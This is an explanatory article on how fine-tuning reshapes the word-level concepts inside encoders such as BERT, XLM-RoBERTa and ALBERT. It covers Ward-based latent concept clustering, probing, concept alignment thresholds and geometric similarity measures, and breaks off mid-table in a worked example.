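# How fine-tuning changes the concepts inside pretrained language models

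## Pretraining, fine-tuning and what a layer holds

Fine-tuning trains a language model further on one task, after it has been trained on a large body of general text. A developer takes a published model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, and trains it briefly on labelled examples of, for instance, positive and negative film reviews. The resulting classifier usually works well, but it is harder to see what the extra training does inside the model. Before fine-tuning, the model's internal vectors for words already form recognisable groups, such as past-tense verbs or names connected with television. Researchers want to know which of those groups survive, what replaces the others, and whether the replacements affect the classifier's decisions.

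Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) reported in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* that the lower layers of a fine-tuned model keep many of the general groupings of words, while the upper layers replace them with groupings tied to the task. Some of these task groupings contain words almost only from sentences of one output class. They also reported that adding words from these class-tied groupings to a sentence can flip the classifier's decision. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

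### From a sentence to a set of vectors

An invented film review reads, "The plot is thin but the acting is wonderful." BERT's tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. It adds a special classification token at the front and a separator at the end, making twelve tokens. The embedding layer turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe this vector as the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its position, and one for which of two possible input segments it belongs to. At this stage, the vector contains no information from the neighbouring words.

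Twelve transformer layers follow, one on top of another. Each takes in the twelve vectors and puts out twelve new ones, and the mixing between words happens in a step called self-attention. Goyal, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) give a compact account in *PoWER-BERT*. Stack the vectors into a matrix M with one row per token. Apart from a scaling factor, each of the layer's twelve attention heads computes

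$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\big[(M W_q)(M W_k)^T\big], \qquad Z = A\,(M W_v),$$

where the three W matrices are learned weights. Every row of A sums to 1, so the new row for "wonderful" is a weighted average of material from all twelve tokens, "acting" and "but" included. The layer joins the results of its heads, adds them to the old vectors and passes each position through a small feed-forward network.

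A word's representation at a layer is the vector that the layer computes for that word in its context. The space of all representations at a layer is called the layer's latent space. BERT computes thirteen vectors for each token in the review, counting the one from the embedding layer, for a total of 156. The classifier directly uses only the final vector of the classification token. An output head multiplies this vector by a small weight matrix and converts the result into a probability for each class. With two classes, the head adds 1,536 weights to BERT's 110 million.

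By the upper layers, the vector for "wonderful" also carries information about the rest of the sentence. Klafka and Ettinger (2020) tested this in *Spying on your neighbors*, using five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge". They took the vector of one word from the final layer of pretrained BERT and trained a classifier to predict a property of a different word. The classifier could reliably tell whether the subject was singular or plural, and whether it was animate, from any of the other words, though less reliably from the object noun. It identified the subject's gender only about 75% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. With older word vectors that ignore context, the classifier did no better than chance, so the information must have come from the mixing between words.

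Fine-tuning seems to spread information about the sentence's class across positions in the same way. Goyal and colleagues had the classification head of a BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews read other positions instead of the classification token. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 percentage points on average, from 92.43%. But they pad short inputs to a fixed length, and the average may include padding positions, so the figure is weaker evidence about actual words than it looks.

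Goyal and colleagues also found that the vectors within one input grow more alike from layer to layer. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found nearly the reverse in pretrained BERT, where words of the same sentence mostly grow less alike in the upper layers, though they stay more alike than random words. Part of the difference may come from the measurement rather than from fine-tuning, because Ethayarajh subtracted the similarity that any two random words show at a given layer, while Goyal and colleagues reported raw similarity.

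In both studies, context strongly affects a word's vector. Ethayarajh found that a word's vectors in different sentences are less similar in higher layers. Even a neutral word like "plot" can therefore have different kinds of vectors in positive and negative reviews. If a group of vectors at the top of a fine-tuned model comes entirely from positive reviews, the words in it may be positive themselves, or they may be neutral words that appeared in positive reviews.

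### Pretraining and fine-tuning

BERT's pretraining used about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a mask token, and trained the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. In a second, smaller task, the model predicted whether one passage really followed another. Neither task needed human labels. A model can fill the gap in "The plot is thin but the acting is ___" more accurately if it represents that an adjective fits, that the subject is a film, and that "but" after a complaint usually introduces praise.

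Generative models such as the GPT series are trained to predict the next token, and each token can draw only on those to its left. A word's position therefore limits how much of the sentence its vector can reflect. For example, the vector for "plot" cannot contain anything about "wonderful", which comes later. Klafka and Ettinger found that GPT's vectors gave no information about later words.

Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, adds a new output head and trains everything together on labelled examples. The loss for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct label. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would alter that loss, working from the head down through layer 12 to the embeddings, and the optimiser shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Devlin and colleagues made three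 passes over the data for the tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. They said any result in their paper could be reproduced in at most an hour on one of Google's Cloud TPU machines.

Each label applies to a whole sentence, so no label marks "wonderful" as a positive word, and the classification head does not take that word's final vector as input. Word vectors still change, because the classification token draws on them in earlier layers and every position passes through the same layer weights. The purpose of the classification vector changes a great deal, since Devlin and colleagues note that before fine-tuning it is not a meaningful summary of the sentence.

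Two variants of fine-tuning matter for newer models. Supervised fine-tuning of a generative model keeps the next-token loss from pretraining but applies it to example answers to prompts, written by people or other models. Low-rank adaptation freezes the pretrained weights and trains only pairs of small matrices, whose products are added to some of the model's large weight matrices.

### The models and tasks of the 2022 study

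Durrani and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of three encoders, which are models that read a whole text in both directions and do not generate text. Each has 12 layers and 768-dimensional vectors. They count 13 layers because they include the embedding layer.

The first is BERT-base-cased, which distinguishes capital letters. The second, XLM-RoBERTa, learned from web text in 100 languages by the same masked-word method. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) report in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* that its base version has 270 million parameters, but about 190 million of them belong to its vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, so its layers are no bigger than BERT's. The third, ALBERT, applies a single set of layer weights twelve times, which reduces the base version to 12 million parameters (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019, *ALBERT*). Fine-tuning therefore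 cannot change ALBERT's top layer without changing the bottom one, which makes it a useful comparison for a claim that lower and upper layers behave differently.

The three tasks, with invented examples, are these:

| Task | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | "A slow first hour, then pure joy." | positive |
| Inference (MNLI) | "The shop shut at noon." / "The shop was open all evening." | contradiction |
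| Hate speech (HateXplain) | "People like that should be driven out of town." | toxic |

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) includes SST-2 and MNLI. SST-2 has about 67,000 training examples from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. MNLI has 393,000 pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Single words help more in judging sentiment than in inference, where the label depends on how two sentences relate.

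The hate-speech data come from *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), a set of 20,148 Twitter and Gab posts collected by searching for words on a list of abusive terms. Three annotators judged each post as hateful, offensive or normal and marked the words that justified each judgement. The "toxic" category combines hateful and offensive posts. Three of the marked words appear in 30% of the hateful posts, and another three appear in 47% of the offensive ones. A classifier could therefore label many of these posts correctly by spotting particular words, which would make word groups tied to a class easier to find.

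Its labels are also noisy. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a newer model's predictions differed from the official labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed those 597 posts and found the official label doubtful in 335. They checked only the disagreements, so the count leaves out any doubtful labels that matched the model's predictions.

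All three models are small and old by current standards, but their basic design is still in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), on fast alternatives to large language models, describes the same arrangement of encoder and classification token, and adds that other tokens and middle layers hold useful information that the classification vector discards. Most attention has moved to generative models with billions of parameters, and later sections cover how much of the 2022 account applies to them.

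### Probes and the order of the layers

To tell what fine-tuning changed, researchers need to know what the layers represented beforehand. Much of that knowledge comes from probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's representations, while the model itself stays fixed. If the probe does well on new examples, the representations contained information about that property.

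*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the long dispute over how much to conclude from a probe's good score. A probe can find some usable information even in a network with random weights. A flexible probe may also memorise which word goes with which label. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed giving every word form an arbitrary label, training the same probe on those labels, and subtracting the resulting score from the original one.

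$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the arbitrary labels}$$

Even when selectivity is high, a probe's success does not establish that the model uses the information, because the probe is trained separately from the model. Belinkov cites experiments in which probes recovered a property that was useless for the task the model was trained on.

The best-known result comes from *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), which probed the 24-layer version of pretrained BERT by giving the probe one more layer at a time and recording how much each addition helped. Parts of speech came earliest, then phrases, grammatical dependencies, who did what to whom, and last the links between expressions that refer to the same thing. This order holds on average, but individual sentences can break it. In a sports report saying that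 a player "smoked toronto", the probes on the lower layers of the 12-layer model classified Toronto as a city. They classified it as a team only after identifying it as the thing being "smoked".

In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern without using probes. They grouped the word vectors of seven pretrained models and compared the groups with linguistic categories. Groups of words that share a suffix or a string of letters were most common in the lower layers. Groups that match parts of speech and other grammatical or semantic tags peaked around layers 8 to 10 of 12. ALBERT again differed, with much less variation from layer to layer.

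Grammatical information is already present in the early layers, so the usual summary, which places word form in the lower layers and syntax and meaning in the higher ones, is too simple as an account of where information is present. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In English, linear probes could identify a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", with 80 to 100% accuracy in the early layers. Accuracy was lower in the higher layers, and fell most steeply in encoders like BERT. For inflection, such as past tense or plural, accuracy stayed at around 90% or better in every layer. There are far more dictionary forms than inflections to choose between, which may explain part of the difference. Tenney and colleagues likewise found that 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at the embedding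 layer, before the model had used any context.

The part-of-speech groups of Sajjad and colleagues may peak so much later because grouping vectors by distance depends on all the directions in the latent space together, whereas a probe can succeed using only a few. In a low layer, most of the distance between two words may come from their spelling, even when a probe can detect their grammar. A probe could therefore still detect past tense in a fine-tuned model long after past-tense verbs had stopped forming a separate group, which is why the 2022 study compared the groups directly.

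## Concepts as clusters of word representations

An encoded concept is one of the K clusters that an algorithm forms from the vectors a single layer computes for the words of a dataset. The algorithm uses only the vectors, not grammatical tags or task labels. One cluster in BERT contains nouns ending in "y", and another contains names connected with television. Cluster 227 in layer 10 of the BERT model that Durrani and colleagues fine-tuned on hate speech contains racial slurs. An encoded concept need not be meaningful, because the algorithm would return K clusters even if the vectors had no structure.

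### Latent Concept Analysis

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, introduced the procedure, which Durrani and colleagues call Latent Concept Analysis. In the fine-tuning study it runs as follows:

1. Run the task's training data through the model and collect the vector of each word at each layer. Where the tokeniser has cut a word into pieces, average the vectors of the pieces.
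2. Take the vectors of one layer and put each in a cluster of its own.
3. Work out what it would cost to merge each pair of clusters, and merge the cheapest pair.
4. Repeat step 3 until K clusters remain.
5. Do the same for every other layer, and then for the other model on the same data.

With K = 600 and 13 layers, each model has 7,800 clusters. The clustering runs separately on each layer, so cluster 227 in one layer has no connection with cluster 227 in another.

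The cost in step 3 follows Ward's minimum-variance criterion. It is the amount by which a merger would raise the total squared distance between the vectors and the means of their clusters. For clusters A and B,

$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\;\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2,$$

where |A| is the number of vectors in A and μ with a subscript is a cluster's mean. The distance is squared Euclidean distance, which adds up the squared differences over all 768 dimensions. The fraction in front makes large clusters expensive to merge. If the means are equally far apart, merging two clusters of 100 vectors costs 100 times as much as merging two single vectors.

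Suppose a layer has only two dimensions and represents six words from two invented reviews, "a wonderful film, a fine cast" and "a dull film, no plot".

| Word | Review | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| film | good | (6, 1) |
| wonderful | good | (6, 3) |
| cast | good | (8, 0) |
| film | bad | (1, 1) |
| plot | bad | (0, 0) |
| dull | bad | (1, 4) |

For two single vectors the fraction is ½, so merging "film" and "plot" from the bad review costs ½ × (1² + 1²) = 1. No other pair is cheaper. The next merger joins "film" and "wonderful" from the good review, at ½ × 2² = 2, and their mean is (6, 2). Adding "cast" to that pair costs ⅔ × (2² + 2²) = 5.33, which is less than the 8.33 for adding "dull" to the other pair. The whole sequence is:

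| Merger | Cost | Clusters left |
|---|---|---|
| film (bad) + plot | 1 | 5 |
| film (good) + wonderful | 2 | 4 |
| cast joins film (good) and wonderful | 5.33 | 3 |
| dull joins film (bad) and plot | 8.33 | 2 |
| the two remaining clusters | 54.17 | 1 |

Stopping at K = 2 leaves one cluster for each review. The algorithm separates the good review from the bad one without labels because the representations of their words lie far apart in this made-up layer.

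### Words and occurrences of words

The word "film" is now in both clusters, {film, wonderful, cast} and {film, plot, dull}. The two concepts overlap if a concept is a set of words, but not if it is a set of word occurrences, each with its own vector, because "film" in the good review and "film" in the bad one are different occurrences.

Durrani and colleagues use "word" in both senses. They formally define a concept as a set of unique words, but when they compare clusters with output classes, they say that a word means a single occurrence. The choice affects the result because a word like "film" appears in both positive and negative reviews. If all its occurrences are treated as one word, it can never count towards a concept whose words appear only in positive reviews. If each occurrence is treated separately, the "film" in a positive review can count towards that concept.

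Real models do split words in this way. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024), which uses the same clustering to explain single predictions, shows the word "trump" spread over several clusters that capture different facets of it. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the split follows the output class. Its method assigns each occurrence of a word to one of a fixed list of learned vectors. It assigned "entertainment" in a negative film review to a vector whose members came 91% from negative reviews, and in a positive review to one whose members came 97% from positive reviews. Depending on the model and dataset, between 28% and 76% of content words had a most common vector that differed between classes. Some of these differences will be due to chance, since a word that occurs only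 a few times can easily have a different most common vector in each class.

### How many clusters

In the toy example, the merging criterion stays below 9 for the first four mergers and jumps to 54 at the fifth, so two clusters fit the data well. Real layers show no such jump. The elbow method plots the variance within clusters against K and looks for the point where adding clusters stops reducing it much. Sajjad and colleagues found no such point in their models. The variance kept falling, which favoured ever more clusters, many with fewer than five words. The silhouette score compares each vector's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. It was highest at 10 clusters, which is too few to separate much of a vocabulary.

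Very small clusters can match human categories by chance. Durrani and colleagues give the example of a cluster containing only "bad" and "worse". It would count as an adjective concept because both words are adjectives, but two words are little evidence that the model groups adjectives together. If three words in ten are nouns, two randomly chosen words will both be nouns 9% of the time, while six will all be nouns less than 0.1% of the time. The study therefore counts only clusters with more than five different words.

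They tried values of K from 200 to 1,600 and chose 600 as a balance between many tiny clusters and a few huge ones, though they accepted that it might not be the best value. They repeated all their experiments with K = 1,000 and saw the same patterns. This check is weaker than it sounds because the algorithm never undoes a merger. For the same vectors, the 600 clusters are the 1,000 clusters after 400 more mergers, so at least 200 clusters must be identical in both. The repeat does show that the results hold under a moderate change in the number of clusters, but a different clustering algorithm could group the vectors differently.

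### What people found in BERT's clusters

Dalvi and colleagues tested whether people find clusters from pretrained BERT meaningful. They drew 250,000 sentences from a news collection and discarded function words such as "the", as well as words that occurred only once or more than ten times. They grouped the remaining occurrences, about 210,000, into K = 1,000 clusters. Three annotators examined 279 randomly chosen clusters from the final layer, along with the sentences in which the words appeared, and judged 243 (87.1%) to be meaningful.

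The annotators also looked at pairs of sibling clusters, which the algorithm would merge next. Of the 187 pairs, 142 formed a meaningful larger group. For example, two siblings both contained decimal numbers, all of which get the same tag from a part-of-speech tagger, but one held percentages and the other sums of money.

Other clusters reflected associations in BERT's training text. One contained "Moms" and "Granny" along with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". It also included "housekeeping" from a sentence about welfare staff uncovering an error in disability benefits, though nothing in that sentence suggested a woman.

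The 87.1% may overstate how many clusters are meaningful, because any shared property counted, from a common suffix to a common topic, and people are good at finding something that a list of words has in common. The annotators did not judge any random groups of words, which would have shown how often they find a pattern where there is none. The reported agreement (a kappa of 0.61 for the first question and 0.64 for the second, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) is between each annotator and the consolidated answer. Agreement between any two annotators may have been lower, since their own answers helped determine the consolidated one.

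Of the 174 labels the annotators needed, 152 concerned meaning and only one concerned syntax, probably in part because the researchers had discarded function words. Existing linguistic categories covered far fewer clusters than the annotators' labels did. Only 30% of the 1,000 clusters matched a part-of-speech tag, meaning that at least 90% of the words in the cluster had that tag. Merging the tags into nine broad classes, such as verbs of any form, raised the share to 50%.

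### Seven base models compared

Human labelling is slow, so Sajjad and colleagues replaced the annotators with a large set of existing categories. Their framework, ConceptX, compares each cluster with spelling patterns, parts of speech, grammatical roles, semantic tags and two word lists: WordNet, which groups words by meaning, and LIWC, which groups them by psychological theme. They applied it to every layer of seven pretrained models, again with K = 1,000 and a 90% threshold. The table gives the average share of clusters that matched a category, first with detailed tags and then with broader ones.

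| Base model | Any category | Any category, broad tags | Part of speech | Part of speech, broad tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, cased | 47.2% | 61.5% | 13% | 42% |
| BERT, uncased | 50.4% | 63.6% | 16% | 43% |
| Multilingual BERT | 66.0% | 77.7% | 26% | 53% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 72.4% | 81.0% | 24% | 47% |
| RoBERTa | 50.1% | 62.9% | 18% | 43% |
| ALBERT | 51.6% | 64.0% | 17% | 42% |
| XLNet | 43.6% | 55.3% | 17% | 39% |

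A higher match does not mean a better model, since XLNet has the lowest overall match but outperforms BERT on the GLUE tasks. The two multilingual models score highest partly because they split words into smaller pieces, as their vocabularies have to cover many languages. Many of their clusters then form around shared strings of letters, which accounted for up to 48% of clusters.

Many of the clusters that matched no category were still easy to describe. One mixed place names with the adjectives derived from them, so it fell between two categories. Others contained several forms of verbs with related meanings. After fine-tuning, a cluster may stop matching "past-tense verb" merely because present-tense forms have joined it. So a drop in matches can come from either a small regrouping or a real loss of grammatical structure.

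Sajjad and colleagues also tested ConceptX on a second sample of news text with a different vocabulary and found largely the same trends from layer to layer, with slight differences for WordNet and LIWC. But both samples came from the same news collection, whereas the fine-tuning study clusters film reviews, sentence pairs and social media posts.

### Clusters, directions and probes

In a clustering, every vector belongs to exactly one group. Much other work treats a concept as a direction in latent space. The further a vector extends along that direction, the more strongly it has the concept, and it can have many concepts at once. The vector for "wonderful" could score highly on directions for adjectives, for praise and for the end of a sentence.

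In the toy example, the second coordinate is 0 or 1 for the nouns and 3 or 4 for the adjectives, so a probe with access to the labels would separate them perfectly by drawing a line at 2. Clustering misses this distinction because the vectors differ much more along the first coordinate, so both final clusters mix nouns with an adjective.

Unlike a probe, clustering can find concepts that researchers haven't thought to label, such as decimal numbers that are percentages.

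Newer work combines groups with directions. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divided the latent spaces of two generative models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, into as many as 32,000 regions. Each region has a centre and ten directions along which its members vary. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "in", and others covered a broad theme such as films. Adding regions made more of them narrow, to a degree that depended on the model. With 32,000 regions, most of Llama's were still broad, while Gemma's were mainly tied to particular tokens.

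A broad idea such as emotion usually took up several neighbouring regions, so the number of clusters is a poor guide to the number of concepts. The same K may also suit one model better than another. This mismatch matters less when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, because they have the same architecture and vocabulary. But fine-tuning could still change how tightly the vectors bunch together, and therefore what 600 clusters can separate.

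### The cost, and a cheaper method

Ward clustering needs the distance between every pair of vectors. For 250,000 vectors, there are about 31 billion distances, and doubling the number of vectors quadruples the number of distances. The vectors fit in less than a gigabyte, but Durrani and colleagues needed 400 gigabytes of memory to cluster them. This limits the method to small and medium-sized datasets. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2023) therefore compared other clustering algorithms in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, and more efficient algorithms allowed them to extend the approach to large language models and to phrases.

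The usual alternative that takes less compute is k-means. It starts with K centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps. But Dalvi and colleagues found that BERT's clusters are irregular in shape and that assigning new words to the nearest cluster mean gave inaccurate results. In a neighbouring field, *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) tested ways of finding a language's words in unlabelled data. It found that k-means tends to make clusters of similar size, even though word frequencies are very uneven, and that methods that build clusters from the bottom up recovered the words better.

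Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, train a small network to do the grouping instead. The language model stays frozen. An encoder adjusts each word vector h slightly to give z, and the system replaces z with the nearest entry e in a codebook, a list of 400 learned vectors. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from that entry alone. Training minimises

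$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + 0.25\,\lVert z - e \rVert^2,$$

where ĥ is the rebuilt vector. The first term rewards entries that preserve the information in the vectors assigned to them. The second keeps the encoder's output close to the chosen entry, and adjusts only the encoder. The entries themselves follow a running average of the vectors assigned to them, and the system moves entries that go unused for long to places where the fit is worst. After training, all the words that share an entry form one concept, and the average of their encoded vectors represents it.

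The codebook method compares each word with only 400 entries, however large the dataset. Yu and colleagues measured running time and memory use on film reviews with the generative model Qwen2.5-3B. Hierarchical clustering took about 3.5 hours for 100,000 vectors, used 229 gigabytes for 200,000, and failed beyond that. For 500,000 vectors, k-means took about 7 minutes and 17.5 gigabytes, and the codebook took about 9 minutes and 2.5 gigabytes. The codebook assigns vectors to the nearest centre, as k-means does, so it may share some of the trouble with irregular groups.

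To test whether the concepts matter to the model, they removed them. They took the vector from which the model makes its decision, found the concept vector v assigned to it, and subtracted the part of h that lies along v:

$$h_{\perp} = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v.$$

They then measured how much the model's confidence in its prediction changed. A larger change suggests that the concept carried more of the information behind the decision. On film reviews the changes were:

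| Model | Preparation for the task | Hierarchical | k-means | Codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | fine-tuned | 0.502 | 0.508 | 0.495 |
| RoBERTa | fine-tuned | 0.484 | 0.499 | 0.493 |
| Llama-2-7B | prompted only | 0.041 | 0.023 | 0.060 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | prompted only | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.090 |

The codebook had the largest average change across all 12 combinations of model and dataset, with the clearest advantage in the generative models. The three methods hardly differ for the encoders fine-tuned on film reviews, so the older clusters are worse there mainly in speed and memory use.

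However, a large change does not show that the removal erased the information. Garg and colleagues ran a similar test on a fine-tuned RoBERTa, using a probe to read the class of a film review from its vector. After the removal, the probe's accuracy was only 5.9%. With two classes, a probe with no information would be right about half the time, so the removal had mostly pushed the vectors to the opposite class. In 8 of 9 comparisons, removing the identified concept did more damage than removing another concept from the same codebook, which suggests the effect is at least partly specific to the concept.

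Fine-tuning could explain the gap between the encoders and the generative models, since training on one task may concentrate the decision in a few directions, but so could other differences between them. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa and only gave Llama and Qwen written instructions. The two pairs also differ in size, architecture, and which vector the test alters, which is the classification token in the encoders and the final token in the generative models. Isolating the effect of fine-tuning would require running the same test on one model before and after fine-tuning.

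## How to tell whether two models share a concept

Durrani and colleagues check whether two clusters contain the same words, because cluster numbers cannot show whether a concept in a fine-tuned model already existed in the base model. Other researchers compare the geometry of a whole layer without clustering. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of models.

### The alignment function

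A concept C₁ aligns with a concept C₂ if enough of C₁'s words are also in C₂:

$$C_1 \text{ aligns with } C_2 \quad\text{if}\quad \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1|} \ge \theta.$$

The numerator is the number of words the two concepts share, the denominator is the number of words in C₁, and θ is the threshold. Durrani and colleagues set θ to 0.95 and consider only concepts with more than five different words.

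The order of the two concepts matters. Suppose C₁ has 20 words, and 19 of them are among the 60 words of C₂. C₁ aligns with C₂ because 19/20 = 0.95, but C₂ does not align with C₁ because 19/60 ≈ 0.32. The function tests whether one concept lies almost entirely inside another, which is a looser requirement than the two being the same. A symmetric measure could divide the 19 shared words by the 61 words that occur in either concept, which gives 0.31.

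The study uses the function for three comparisons:

| Comparison | C₁ | C₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters with human tags | a cluster | all words with one tag, such as past-tense verb |
| Clusters with class labels | a cluster | all words that occur only in sentences of one class |
| Fine-tuned model with base model | a cluster from one model | a cluster from the other |

When a cluster is compared with a human tag, the number of shared words has to be divided by the size of the cluster. A tag such as "noun" covers thousands of words, so no cluster of 20 could contain 95% of them. In the earlier ConceptX study, Sajjad and colleagues gave a formula that divides by the size of the human-defined concept instead. That looks like a mistake, because they also explain that a cluster containing "good" and "great" would match "adjective" if over 90% of its words are adjectives.

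Durrani and colleagues trained BERT-based taggers to produce the tags. There are 48 tags for parts of speech, 73 for meaning, 22 for phrases, and 1,272 for the ways a word can combine with its neighbours. The taggers are right about 95 to 97% of the time on their own test data, close to the 95% threshold. If each word occurred once and errors fell at random, about 28% of ten-word clusters that really contained a single part of speech would miss the threshold because of a tagging error. These errors affect the base and fine-tuned models alike, so they distort the comparison between them less than they distort the totals.

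### When concepts split or merge

The choice of C₁ can reverse the result of a comparison between models. Suppose fine-tuning splits one concept of 40 words into two concepts of 20, or merges two concepts of 20 words into one of 40.

| Change | Base concepts that align with a fine-tuned one | Fine-tuned concepts that align with a base one |
|---|---|---|
| One concept splits in two | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
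| Two concepts merge into one | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |

Counting base concepts shows how many old groups have stayed together, even if they are now part of a larger group. Counting fine-tuned concepts shows how many new groups come from a single old one. Merging and splitting are both likely in the same layer because the algorithm always stops at 600 clusters. If it merges two old groups in one part of the latent space, it has to divide words more finely in another.

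Durrani and colleagues do not make clear which model's concepts they counted as C₁. They describe their method as aligning the fine-tuned model's concepts to the base model's, which suggests that C₁ is the fine-tuned concept. But they report their results only as "aligned concepts/total concepts in a layer", without naming the model. For class labels, they explicitly require 95% of the cluster's words to come from the class, but the cluster need not contain 95% of the class's words.

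### The overlap matrix and its missing baseline

To compare two models, the study repeats the test for every pair of layers. For layer i of the base model and layer j of the fine-tuned model, the overlap is

$$M_{ij} = 100 \times \frac{\text{number of aligned concepts}}{\text{number of concepts in the layer}}.$$

If 240 of 600 concepts align, the matrix entry is 40%. With 13 layers in each model, the matrix has 169 entries. The diagonal entries compare each layer with the same layer before fine-tuning. The other entries can show whether a concept has moved, for example from layer 8 of the base model to layer 4 of the fine-tuned one.

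An entry of 40% is hard to interpret without knowing what the overlap would be if fine-tuning had changed nothing important. Clustering the same vectors twice would give 100%, unless ties were broken differently. But a tiny shift in the vectors can lower the overlap by changing an early merge and the later merges that depend on it. Even at the embedding layer, only 52% of BERT's concepts overlapped after fine-tuning on film reviews.

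One useful baseline is to cluster the same base model's representations on two samples of text and compare the clusters using only words that occur in both. Another is to fine-tune the same model twice with different random seeds and compare the results. Neither Durrani and colleagues nor Sajjad and colleagues report the overlap between clusters for either baseline. When Sajjad and colleagues repeated their analysis with other settings, they compared only the trends across layers, not the clusters themselves.

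The closest available figure comes from an appendix in which Durrani and colleagues compare different layers of the same base model. Overlap reached 40% in layers up to the fifth and was below 10% in higher ones. Some mismatch is expected because different layers serve different functions. Still, overlap in the upper layers can be low even without fine-tuning, and clusters there may be less stable.

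Chance matches should be rare. If C₂ contained a fifth of the vocabulary, six randomly chosen words would all fall inside it about 0.006% of the time. An overlap of 10% is therefore probably well above chance, but nobody knows how far it is below the achievable maximum.

### What a comparison of members leaves out

A concept that keeps 47 of its 50 words scores 0.94, just below the 0.95 threshold, and counts as lost. Concepts with fewer than 20 words need a perfect match, since even 18 out of 19 is only 0.947. If a hundred concepts of ten words each exchanged one word for a new one, the overlap would fall from 100% to zero, although 90% of the words would still be grouped together as before. Durrani and colleagues found consistent patterns at lower and higher thresholds, so the trend across layers does not depend on this threshold, though the percentages might.

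Comparing lists of unique words also doesn't show which occurrences of a word have moved between concepts. A concept in the base model containing "film" from positive reviews can match one in the fine-tuned model containing "film" from negative reviews. The study runs the same text through both models, so it could have matched individual occurrences instead.

Finally, the function does not account for where a concept lies in the latent space. Ward clustering depends only on the distances between vectors, so rotating the whole space changes no cluster. This is an advantage, because a rotation preserves all the relations between words. But the function also registers no change when a group of words moves together from one side of the space to the other. Geometric measures are designed to detect such a move.

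### Three measures of geometry

Cosine similarity compares two vectors by the angle between them:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Researchers can use it to compare a word's vectors before and after fine-tuning because the fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so the two models' dimensions initially correspond. But a rotation of the whole layer lowers the cosines even though the words keep the same relations to one another.

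Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, avoids this by comparing relations between examples. Let X and Y be tables with one row per example and one column per dimension, after subtracting each column's mean. The linear version, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, recommended for comparing networks, is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^T X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^T X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^T Y \rVert_F},$$

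where the subscript F marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result is the cosine similarity between two large tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which hold the dot products of every pair of examples. It runs from 0 to 1, and rotating a layer or scaling it uniformly has no effect.

Stretching some dimensions more than others changes the CKA score. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this, partly because a measure unaffected by any reversible linear change would give the same score to every pair of full-rank representations with at least as many dimensions as examples. They also argued that the directions with the most variation are meaningful, since these tend to be similar in networks trained from different starting weights.

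Orthogonal Procrustes distance first rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and then measures what is left over. After centring both tables and scaling them to a Frobenius norm of 1,

$$d_P(X, Y) = \min_{R^T R = I} \lVert X - Y R \rVert_F = \sqrt{2 - 2\,\lVert X^T Y \rVert_*},$$

where R is a rotation or reflection, and the starred norm is the sum of the singular values. The distance is 0 for layers that are identical up to rotation and scale, and at most √2, or about 1.41. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, uses both this distance and 1 − CKA to measure how much each layer changes.

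### A case where the measures disagree

In this invented layer, each row stands for ten similar words with the same vector. The first coordinate separates adjectives from nouns. In the base model, the second coordinate separates words about people from words about films.

| Words like | Base | Regrouped | Stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| charming | (10, 1) | (10, 1) | (1, 10) |
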